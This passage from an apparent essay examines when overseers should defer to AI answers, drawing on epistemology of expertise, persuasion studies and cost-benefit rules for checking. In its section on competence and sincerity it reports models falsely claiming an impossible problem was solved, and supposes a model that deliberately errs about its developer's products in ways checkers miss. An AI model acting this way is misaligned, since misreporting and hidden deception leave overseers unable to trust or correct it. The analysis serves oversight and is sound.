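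The success doesn't seem to depend on one company's methods. On 23 November both companies released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. They established different bounds on the size of certain calculations (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so one company was not simply repeating the other's theorem. But both probably combined text, practice and tools, so the two proofs can't show which mattered most.

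An experiment could test how much of a model's mathematical skill comes from text and how much from practice. Researchers could take a model trained only on text, give one copy graded practice in mathematics, and leave another unchanged. They would then give both copies the same problems, with and without access to the proof checker Lean, using only problems whose solutions appeared after the training text was collected. If the unpractised copy solved many of them with Lean, text would have supplied most of the skill, and the checker would only have filtered out the model's mistakes. If it solved hardly any, the model would have needed practice to use what it had learned from text.

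### Diagnosis by consultation

Medicine combines symbolic and physical work, and the best recent evidence concerns the symbolic part. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis, as a doctor does in a consultation. The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases, which came from the New England Journal of Medicine.

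| Cases | AI system correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system did about equally well on both sets, while the physicians did noticeably worse on the hard one. One explanation is that rare diseases are harder for a physician who may never have seen them than for a system that has read the published descriptions. The gap on the hard cases also partly reflects who took part, because a generalist would normally consult a specialist about such a patient. The physicians' 36 percent therefore understates what the medical profession can do. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system still led by 33 percentage points on those.

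The simulated diagnosis task had all three features. The simulation supplied information about the patient when a system requested it, every case had a known answer to mark against, and much of what distinguishes one disease from another is in textbooks and journals. With a real patient, someone has to notice that a man is paler than he was yesterday or feel that his abdomen is rigid, and then think it worth mentioning. The correct diagnosis may take weeks to emerge, and sometimes it never does.

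The study therefore supports using such a system as a consultant that makes suggestions based on the findings a doctor at the bedside reports. It doesn't show how much less accurate the system would be if an inexperienced person reported the findings and missed some.

### Advice at the laboratory bench

A model that can't do physical work might still help a beginner do it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted molecular biology laboratory tasks. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

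Very few participants finished, and access to the models made no detectable difference. The completion rate was 5.2 percent with the models and 6.6 percent without, or about four people compared with five. The group with models usually did somewhat better on individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though chance could have produced a gap of that size. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The trial does show that a fluent adviser is not enough to turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in one summer.

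In the tutoring experiment, by contrast, novices improved after reading GPT-4o's page of eight steps, because their task was to reply to a child by text message and they could act on advice like "acknowledge the effort" immediately. A novice at the bench may know what to do and still do it clumsily, or may not notice that something looks wrong and so never ask about it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. But they would still depend on the novice to describe or photograph the bench, and many of the mistakes models made in late 2026 were still in reading images.

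This result counts against using hypernormal science as a guide to where models can be trusted. Routine molecular biology is Collins's main example of a hypernormal domain, though even there Shrager needed about a year in the laboratory. Research mathematics fits the category poorly, yet models have contributed far more to it than to molecular biology. Collins and Thorne could fairly answer that they were predicting what machines could do, and that a robot following the manual might succeed where a novice with a chatbot did not. The robot's success would then come from engineering and practice as well as reading.

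### How the features combine

A model seems able to do the work itself if the practice is symbolic, but only to advise somebody else if it isn't. It can learn the work from written know-how or from attempts that are easy to check, and one can partly make up for a lack of the other. No textbook contained the strange code in the Unique Games proof, but a system that can test its own attempts may find what nobody has written down. Diagnoses in real hospitals are hard to check, so a system has to rely more on what doctors have recorded.

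Symbolic tasks should be hardest to master when answers are hard to check and the written knowledge is unsettled. Collins and Thorne reach a similar conclusion about sciences that bear on policy. Their example is the science of Covid lockdowns, which has to account for how far people will obey the rules and for the effects on schools and the economy. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute, because the judgements involved depend on moral codes and social understanding. That may be too pessimistic, since a model could still catch an arithmetical error or find a neglected study. But when qualified people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, it isn't clear what a model would have to do to show it had mastered the subject.

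Suppose a model could reliably predict which new preprints gravitational-wave physicists would ignore, before anyone had written about them and without having practised on the physicists' verdicts. This would count heavily against this scheme, because that judgement rests largely on unwritten know-how and no program can check it. It would mean that models can acquire more from ordinary text than the table below suggests.

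| Task | Is the practice symbolic? | Is checking cheap? | Is the know-how written down? | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated conjecture | Yes | Yes, in Lean | Largely | Proved several famous ones |
| Explaining a proof to specialists | Yes | No | Partly | Mixed, and very poor for the Riemann hypothesis |
| Judging which new papers deserve attention | Yes | No | Often only later | Little tested |
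| Diagnosing a simulated patient | Yes | Yes | Largely | Did better than generalist physicians |
| Diagnosing a patient at the bedside | Partly | Often not | Largely | Not tested by the simulations |
| Tutoring by text message | Yes | No | Partly | Wrote advice that improved novices' replies |
| Routine laboratory biology | No | Slow | Largely | Gave novices no clear advantage |
| Building a TEA laser in 1971 | No | Only once built | No | Untested |
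| Advising on lockdowns | Largely | No | Disputed | Untested |

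## When to take an expert's word: three views

Even in a field where models do well, an overseer has to decide what to do with a particular answer. The official at the research council has a model's verdict that the paper on detectors doesn't deserve a full review, and leans slightly the other way. Philosophers have argued about what a layperson should do when an expert disagrees, and three positions matter here:

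- Preemption holds that an authority's word replaces the layperson's own reasons.
- The total evidence view treats the expert's word as one reason among others, though often a very strong one.
- Verification first, a label for several related arguments, applies to a source that nobody can hold responsible or whose sincerity is unknown. Such a source earns no deference beyond what somebody can check.

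### Preemption

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the best-known statement of preemption in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that an authority's belief gives other people a reason that replaces their own reasons on the matter rather than just adding to them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the risk of a fine against being in a hurry. The driver still has these reasons but doesn't use them to decide whether to stop.

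The main argument for preemption is about track records. Raz imagined an investor who is deciding whether to sell some shares and knows only that a financial expert gets such decisions right more often. If the investor forms an opinion first and then gives the expert's advice some extra weight, the investor's own opinion will still sometimes outweigh the advice. In those cases the investor will make mistakes as often as before. To do as well as the expert, the investor has to follow the advice every time.

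Lackey (2018) reports in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that Zagzebski also cites experiments on predicting which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75 percent of the time, people predict green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right in only 62.5 percent of cases. Rats always choose green and are right in 75 percent of cases.

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren defends preemption but rejects this argument for it. An investor either sells or doesn't, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. A layperson who suspends judgement whenever the expert disagrees may end up with fewer false beliefs than the expert.

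Keren adds that a source can be more reliable than the layperson and still not be good enough. Suppose Al knows almost nothing about a question, and Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to get it wrong. Deferring to Sue may be the best Al can do, but it doesn't justify the belief he forms. On Keren's account, an authority passes on good reasons she already has, so Al needs grounds for thinking Sue has good reasons.

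Keren also thinks trust itself involves preemption. Parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to install hidden cameras. By this standard, an overseer who routinely checks a model's answers doesn't trust the model, however often it is right. This isn't a criticism of the overseer, since checking is part of the job.

### Total evidence

Lackey argues that experts are advisers, like expert witnesses in court, whose testimony jurors weigh with everything else. She points out that the track-record argument shows at most that a layperson should always follow the expert. A layperson could do that without setting any reasons aside, by giving the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh them. Some policies would also do better than always following the expert, such as making an exception when the advice is highly doubtful.

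To notice that advice is doubtful, a person needs the reasons that preemption requires them to set aside. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answers that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority, because the patient trusts the belief that the dose is too high more than the judgement that the physician is a good guide. Lackey replies that comparing the two is just weighing evidence.

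Thomas Grundmann defends preemption against this kind of case in *Preemptive Authority*. He argues that some expert judgements that sound outrageous are true, so laypeople should not reject a judgement just because it sounds outrageous. They can still reject some of the false ones without relying on their own view of the subject, for instance if a patient learns that every other physician disagrees.

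This is a sensible warning for anyone overseeing a model. Dana Moshkovitz thought the construction in the Unique Games proof was bizarre, but the proof was correct.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total evidence view to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
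2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers. Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but in practice it looks a lot like preemption with exceptions, because a user who merely disagrees should still accept the system's answer.

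### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose the official answers 60 percent of yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly, the model answers 95 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. The table shows the expected results for 100 questions.

| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 57 | 38 |
| Model wrong | 3 | 2 |

They disagree on 41 questions, and the model is right on 38 of those. Given a disagreement, the probability that the model is right is therefore

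**0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.03) ≈ 0.93.**

Under both preemption and total evidence, the official should accept the model's answer. The views differ only in how confident the official should be. Under strict preemption, the official should be 95 percent confident, whatever they thought beforehand. Under total evidence, they should be 93 percent confident if they had disagreed with the model and 97 percent if they had agreed. Both views would lead to the same answer for any overseer who is right less often than the model and has no further information.

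The example also supports Raz's warning. If the official overruled the model in a random quarter of their disagreements, the share of right answers would fall from 95 percent to about 86 percent.

Under Keren's option of suspending judgement, an official who accepts an answer only when both agree ends up with 57 true beliefs and 2 false ones, compared with 95 and 5 for someone who always defers. Suspending judgement therefore avoids three false beliefs but gives up 38 true ones. That is worthwhile only if a false belief does at least about 13 times as much harm as a true one does good, which could easily be the case for a decision about a dangerous drug but probably not for most papers.

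The two views can lead to different decisions when the official has information that the model lacks. Suppose the model's answer is that a laboratory's result is sound, but the official heard this morning that the laboratory had found a fault in the instrument. Before the news, the odds were 19 to 1 that the model was right. If such news is 50 times as likely when a result is unsound as when it is sound, the odds become 19 to 50. The probability that the model is right falls to about 28 percent, so the official should now reject the answer.

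A defender of preemption could reach the same verdict by saying that the model is no authority on a question for which it lacks crucial evidence. But the official still has to decide whether the news is serious enough to remove that authority, which is hard to do without weighing the news. Lange suggests giving the model the news and asking again. If the model then explains convincingly why the fault could not have affected the result, the official no longer has an advantage over it.

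Not every private doubt is new information. If the official and the model have read the same paper and the official feels uneasy about it, the 60 percent already reflects how much weight that unease deserves.

The model's 95 percent score is also an average, which can hide how reliable each kind of verdict is. If only 100 of 10,000 papers attacking established physics deserve a full review, and a model correctly judges 95 percent of both the deserving and the undeserving papers, it will recommend reviewing 95 deserving papers and 495 undeserving ones. Its recommendations to review will be right only 16 percent of the time, while its recommendations against review will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The official therefore needs the model's record for the particular kind of verdict it has given.

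Errors are also usually not independent, since a question that is hard for one party is often hard for the other. In the extreme case, the model errs only where the official errs too. The model is then right in every disagreement, and all five of its errors are among the 65 questions on which they agree. An overseer who trusted agreement and checked only the disagreements would find none of the model's errors.

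### When a check is worth its cost

The official can also pay someone to check the answer. A simple rule compares the loss that the check would prevent, on average, with what it costs:

**Check when (probability of error) × (share of errors the check catches) × (loss from an error) > cost of the check.**

Suppose an error would cost the council £10,000, and a specialist who charges £150 to check the model's answer catches 80 percent of errors. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × £10,000, or £400, so it is worth paying for. At 99 percent, the check prevents an average loss of only £80, which is less than the fee. The check breaks even when the model is right about 98.1 percent of the time.

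The rule gives the total evidence view a practical advantage, because the official can use their own opinion to decide which answers to check, even though it is too weak to overrule the model. Suppose the specialist charges £500. An official who gives every answer a 95 percent chance of being right will never pay for a check. But if the errors are independent, a check is worth about £585 after a disagreement and £271 after an agreement. Over 100 questions, checking only the 41 disagreements would cost £20,500 and save an average of £24,000.

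The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a specialist wrongly rejects a correct answer and the council loses whatever that answer was worth. Suppose this happens with 5 percent of correct answers and costs £2,000 each time. For a model that is right 98 percent of the time, the £150 check prevents an average loss of £160 but causes an average loss of £98. The net saving of £62 is less than the price of the check, so the check is no longer worthwhile.

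A check catches a smaller share of mistakes when the checker tends to make the same ones. Another model trained on much the same text may catch 80 percent of mistakes planted for a test but only 20 percent of those that such models make naturally. At 95 percent reliability, the check would then be worth £100 instead of £400.

The rule also assumes that the overseer already knows how often the model errs. A council that stops checking once a model reaches 99 percent accuracy won't notice if an update reduces it to 95 percent. It should keep checking a random sample, even when no single check is worth the money under the rule. A model with a 1 percent error rate would answer 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time. So a clean record on 300 questions is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, at least for questions like those.

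The rule fails more badly when a model errs on purpose, meaning that it could have given the right answer but its training has led it to give a false one in certain circumstances. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time, and all its errors are about its developer's products, which come up in 1 percent of questions. Under the rule, the overseer would skip the £150 check, even though the check is worth £8,000 on those questions. If the model also words its false answers so that the specialist misses them, the catch rate falls to zero and the overseer would skip the check on every question. Skipping it is correct, because this check is useless, but the false answers still need some other kind of check.

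### Competence and sincerity

A source is competent if it can get the answer right. It is sincere if it gives the answer it has most reason to think is right. A track record measures the two together, and only under the conditions in which it was collected. If a source is sincere but incompetent, its record on similar questions is a fair guide to how often it will fail, but an insincere source may answer well for years and then mislead the overseer on the one question where it matters.

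Lange starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which requires an authority to be "able, and prepared" to help the other person. When asking whether an AI system could qualify, Lange shifts the emphasis from beliefs and intentions to superior reliability. This makes it easier for machines to count as authorities, but it drops the requirement to be "prepared" to help, which is the part of the definition that protects against deliberate error.

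The distinction also applies to machines, since some models detected that an engineering problem was impossible and still reported it as solved. They were competent enough to find the flaw, so an overseer who switched to a more capable model might get the same false report. It would be better to find out why a model reports a solution despite reasons to doubt it.

An expert doesn't strictly need to be sincere in the everyday sense. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but reliably teaches it. Pupils can learn biology from this teacher because the lessons are accurate, but they depend on whatever keeps the teacher to the syllabus, such as the school's rules. An overseer depends in the same way on the training that keeps a model's answers accurate, and usually knows much less about that training than pupils know about their school's rules.

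Lackey has since argued, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), that insincere experts are a special difficulty for preemption. If people set aside their own reasons whenever an expert speaks, they lose the evidence that might have warned them about an expert who wants to exploit them. Total evidence does better here, unless the expert can talk people out of their doubts. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI systems will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and plausibly won't be reliably truthful. Weighing such a system's arguments with an open mind could be worse than ignoring them.

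### Verification first

People who put verification first ask what would make a source answerable for what it says. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defend the claim and act accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. Nobody takes this as a real assertion, because the child doesn't grab a favourite toy and run.

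Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible, because it can't feel remorse or suffer punishment. They conclude that its outputs aren't testimony and give nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for them. An official who passes on a model's verdict and later says "the machine said so" is making an excuse rather than justifying the verdict.

They compare AI outputs to those of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Following Brandom, they accept that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as one can read a measuring instrument. They thereby concede much of what an overseer needs, because if a model's verdicts on papers reliably match those of specialists, those verdicts are evidence about the papers whether or not they count as testimony.

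Sparrow and Flenady also don't require people to check every answer, or even to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that someone whose judgement their peers respect has watched the machine over time and found it reliable. In effect, they would have people verify the source and have somebody take responsibility for the result. This is much more practical than verifying each claim, but it has the weakness of any track record, since a person can watch a model for a year without seeing the circumstances in which it misleads.

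Responsibility matters to the overseer mainly as evidence of sincerity. A physicist who misleads a research council risks their career, so the council has some reason to believe the physicist even on a question it can't check. A model has no career to lose, and its developer's reputation may not suffer much from one bad answer to one official. Many philosophers of science go further in thinking that researchers can properly trust only those they can hold accountable. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this view leaves these philosophers without a good account of research that depends on opaque AI tools.

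### Can a machine be an authority?

Philosophers are debating whether to call any AI system an epistemic authority, a source whose word people ought to accept in some domain. Rico Hauswald assessed the arguments on both sides in 2025. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, answered that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held to account. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

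Hauswald asks a good question in the title of the reply *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* Indifference to truth doesn't imply inaccuracy. A thermometer can be accurate without any concern for truth, and developers could train a model to be accurate in the same way. The worry is that an indifferent model may have nothing inside it to keep it accurate outside the conditions it was trained in.

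In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that an AI system can't be an expert, because expertise requires understanding. They allow it only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to a summary by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics. In their view, a person and an AI system working together could be both expert and authority. That may well describe a radiologist with a good image classifier, but it is less help to the official, who doesn't understand gravitational waves and so can't supply the understanding that the model supposedly lacks.

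Others think that the comparison with human experts never required machines to be experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison against Boisseau's criticism, saying it was only meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. They suggest that an AI system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This is a useful way for an overseer to think about a language model, because one can calibrate it like an instrument, on questions with known answers, and also ask it to defend an answer, as one would ask an expert. But a good defence doesn't make up for poor calibration, because a model can produce a fluent argument for a false answer.

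Whether a model counts as an authority matters less than this debate implies. Keren argued in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. The official can rely on a model in the same way if it has a good record on similar papers, while checking a sample and watching for new evidence. Lange thinks that few current AI systems easily meet the standard for authority. The closest are narrow tools, such as clinically validated medical image classifiers that let doctors question odd results.

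### What fluency is good for

Interactional expertise without contributory expertise can justify deference on some questions but not others. Lackey quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions, which helps to sort them. Primary questions are those a field is trying to answer, such as whether a detector can work. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and arguments, and what leading researchers think of them. Goldman allows that someone who knows a lot about only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense.

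That description fits Collins well, since his word on a primary question about gravitational waves was mostly a report of what the physicists thought. Suppose an interactional expert reports the specialists' view correctly 95 percent of the time, and the specialists are right 90 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the interactional expert will be right about 86 percent of the time, including the rare cases where he misreports a wrong view and so gives the right answer. Better fluency can't raise this above the specialists' 90 percent.

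Interactional experts can answer questions about their claims, an important ability that a mere messenger lacks. Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer doctor who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague told her in passing, and she hasn't seen the test results. Her statement is true, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't make it as an expert, because she can't answer the patient's questions about it. Like an interactional expert, a language model can answer such questions, but it may do so whether or not its answer is right, so the ability is weaker evidence of expertise in a model than in Matilda's colleague.

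The table applies this to questions that the official might ask.

| Question | Does interactional expertise warrant deference? |
|---|---|
| What do specialists think is the main source of noise underground? | Yes, if the model's knowledge is recent. Collins's was ten years old |
| Would specialists bother to read this paper? | Yes, once someone has tested the model on new papers |
| Is the paper's argument correct? | Only as a report of specialists' opinion, and a new derivation needs its own check |
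| Will this way of mounting the mirror reduce vibration? | Hardly at all, since someone has to try it |
| Should the council pay for the detector? | No. The answer can inform the council, but the council is responsible for the decision |

The official's original question, whether the paper deserves a full review, is close to the second row because it is mostly about how competent specialists would react. If a model had been shown to predict those reactions for recent papers that no one had yet discussed, the official could reasonably accept its verdict and have a specialist look at a sample of the papers it rejected. Without that test, the model's fluency about gravitational waves is very weak evidence that the official should believe it.

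People can recognize a good question without deferring to whoever asked it. When Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, Barish didn't have to trust him to see that the question mattered. An official can use a model in the same way, by asking it what might be wrong with the paper and sending its questions to someone who can answer them.

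## How well non-experts can judge an expert answer

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a modern version, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. The official at the research council is in roughly this position. The paper's author thinks physicists have designed their detectors wrongly, and the model's answer is that the paper isn't worth a full review.

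The official could try to settle the physics or judge the two sources. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, agrees with him that trying to settle the physics is very unpromising. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging the sources. He was writing about people, so the right-hand column of the table extends his list to models.

| Evidence | For a human expert | Nearest equivalent for a model |
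|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well the expert defends a view against a rival | The model's explanation and its replies to objections |
| Agreement | How many other experts hold the same view | Whether other models give the same answer |
| Credentials | Degrees, posts and other experts' assessments | Benchmark scores, exam results and the developer's name |
| Interests | What the expert stands to gain | What the people who trained or set up the model stand to gain |
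| Track record | Whether past answers turned out to be right | Its score on similar questions with known answers |

### Arguments

A novice can rarely check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how the expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

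A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, which can mislead even specialists at first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. No model wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the appropriate law, and some cited statutes that don't exist. Yet the judgments at first seemed legally valid to the expert jury.

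Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people without special knowledge cope with such arguments. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The last discussion was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 82 percent of students when it argued for the wrong answer and 76 percent when it argued for the right one, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy on that question was 51 percent before the discussion and 47 percent after.

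Students were better at resisting the model when they had prior knowledge, which the official lacks. The opening discussion was about a question they had answered confidently. In the first two experiments, 84 percent of students who had been confidently wrong gave way to the model, compared with 57 percent of those who had been confidently right. A third experiment found a similar gap across its early questions, though not on the first.

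The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time. This suggests that a person's success in arguing is a better indicator of the truth than a model's, though the gaps of 32 and 15 percentage points don't differ significantly. Human advisers did worst, at 26 percent, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves.

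These figures show what a model can do when it is told to persuade and allowed to lie, so they overstate the danger from an ordinary assistant. The students also weren't allowed to look anything up. On the other hand, they were discussing puzzles that an educated person can think through, which few people can do with the noise in an interferometer.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in models' stated confidence between their right and wrong answers. For one group of wrong answers, models reported almost no confidence when the answer came from the user, but up to 60 percent when it was their own. An overseer might therefore get a better estimate by presenting the model's answer as somebody else's, though this method needs testing.

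People can tell good answers from bad to some extent. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), users had more confidence in a model's right answers than in its wrong ones. Displaying uncertainty at a different level of detail did not significantly change that confidence.

An outsider can also check whether a model's citations exist. This takes more patience than expertise, but it is easy to neglect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists tried a system for answering scholarly questions. Only one set out to check the citations, and the others came across wrong ones by accident.

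### Agreement

Goldman warns against simply counting experts. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Suppose expert A asserts a claim *H* and expert B agrees. B's agreement adds evidence for *H* only if

**P(B asserts *H* | A asserts *H*, and *H* is true) > P(B asserts *H* | A asserts *H*, and *H* is false).**

B can fail this test without always agreeing with A. If B agrees with A 80 percent of the time whether A is right or wrong, B's agreement is no evidence that A is right.

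Language models learn from much the same text and can pick up the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

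Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

***p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).**

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 in 100. Gorbett and his co-authors studied 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models' errors averaged 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. At a 10 percent error rate, those correlations imply 4.2 and 3.3 shared errors per 100 false claims, so choosing a second model from a different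 family rather than the same one would prevent less than one shared error per 100. The measured rates of shared error were higher, but the difference was similarly small, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

Other 2026 studies also suggest that different models make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges share about as many errors when they come from different providers as when they come from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. The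 paper suggests overlapping training text as one cause.

Models can also agree on a reading of the evidence that people reject. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose students' difficulties in maths tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses human raters had settled on.

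Asking one model the same question many times is also of little use. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. A model's consistency was only a weak guide to whether it was right, and was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that when separately trained models solve a reasoning problem, their wrong answers vary while votes accumulate for the right one. This is plausible for a calculation that can go wrong in many ways, but the official's question has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. Disagreement is more useful to the official because it proves that at least one model is wrong.

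### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university certifies people who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental. A doctorate is evidence of more than the ability to write a thesis, because abilities tend to be correlated in people, though less so in models. In a test described earlier, one leading model reliably solved nearly all the mathematical problems but far fewer of the visual ones. A model's exam results are therefore a poor guide to abilities the exam didn't test.

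A model's credentials also don't cover material that someone has added to it. Collins, Thorne, two Cardiff physicists and another colleague demonstrated this in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. The physicists chose ten fringe papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that nobody has yet derived from theory. The team gave each set of papers, with some instructions, to a standard version of GPT-5.1 without retraining it. The model answered eleven questions with and without these additions, and the physicists marked each answer out of ten.

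Of the unmodified model's 22 marks, 20 were 7 or higher and two were 6. The modified versions gave fluent, detailed answers that the physicists marked at or near zero. For example, one version derived the fine-structure constant from the best way of packing spheres, although the two have no known connection.

The errors about gravitational waves were harder to notice. The modified model described LIGO's signals as real, but as something other than ripples in spacetime. An outsider who checked its answers against remembered news of LIGO's discovery would have been reassured.

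The team's non-physicists admit that they could not have told the good answers from the bad without help. The team did not test lay readers, so nobody knows how many would have believed the fringe answers. In the second gravitational-wave game, social scientists with no connection to Collins's work could not tell specialists from outsiders either, which makes the team's expectation reasonable. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and presumably knew which answers were which, but the mistakes were too basic for this to matter much.

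An outsider could have caught many of these errors by asking the unmodified model the same questions and comparing the answers. This works here because the errors came from one person's additions, but it would not catch a mistake that both models had learned from the same text.

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests without understanding the subject. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The official can likewise ask who developed a model, who set it up and who would benefit from a particular answer. This works only if somebody discloses those interests. Collins and his co-authors note that a new user of their modified model would not have seen what they had added, so it is safer to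 get a model directly from its developer than through an unknown website.

People who catch a model making mistakes also can't easily tell whether anyone intended them. Some students in the first persuasion experiment had an adviser that argued for the wrong answer in all four early discussions, and they learned after each discussion that the answer was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood that the adviser had made errors at 5.7 and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9.

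### Track record

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can often check it without already knowing the right answers, because many answers become easy to verify later. In 2000, only astronomers could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have a special way of knowing, particularly if each question has too many possible answers for lucky guesses to be likely.

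This kind of evidence carries over to models better than the other four. An overseer can give a model a thousand test questions in an afternoon, which a juror can't do with an expert witness. The overseer needs reliable answers to mark against, but doesn't need to understand the questions.

Jones and colleagues show that someone has to mark the answers. In the last discussion of their third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. The table shows the percentage of students the model persuaded, depending on its record in the four earlier discussions and on whether students had learned the right answer after each one.

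| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67 | 21 |
| Students did not | 38 | 48 |

Without feedback, a record of only wrong answers did not detectably reduce trust in the model (the difference between 38 and 48 could be chance). People who consult a model about an unfamiliar field usually get no feedback, because they ask when they don't know the answer. Trust also started high, with GPT-5 winning 83 percent of the opening disagreements in the fourth experiment, before it had any record.

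A model that had been right four times could persuade 67 percent of students to abandon a correct answer they had been almost sure of. A good record makes a later false answer more dangerous, whether the model gives it by mistake or on purpose. Human advisers gained much less from a good record. In the fourth experiment, they persuaded 51 percent of people after four right answers and 45 percent after a mixed record, while GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent and 55 percent.

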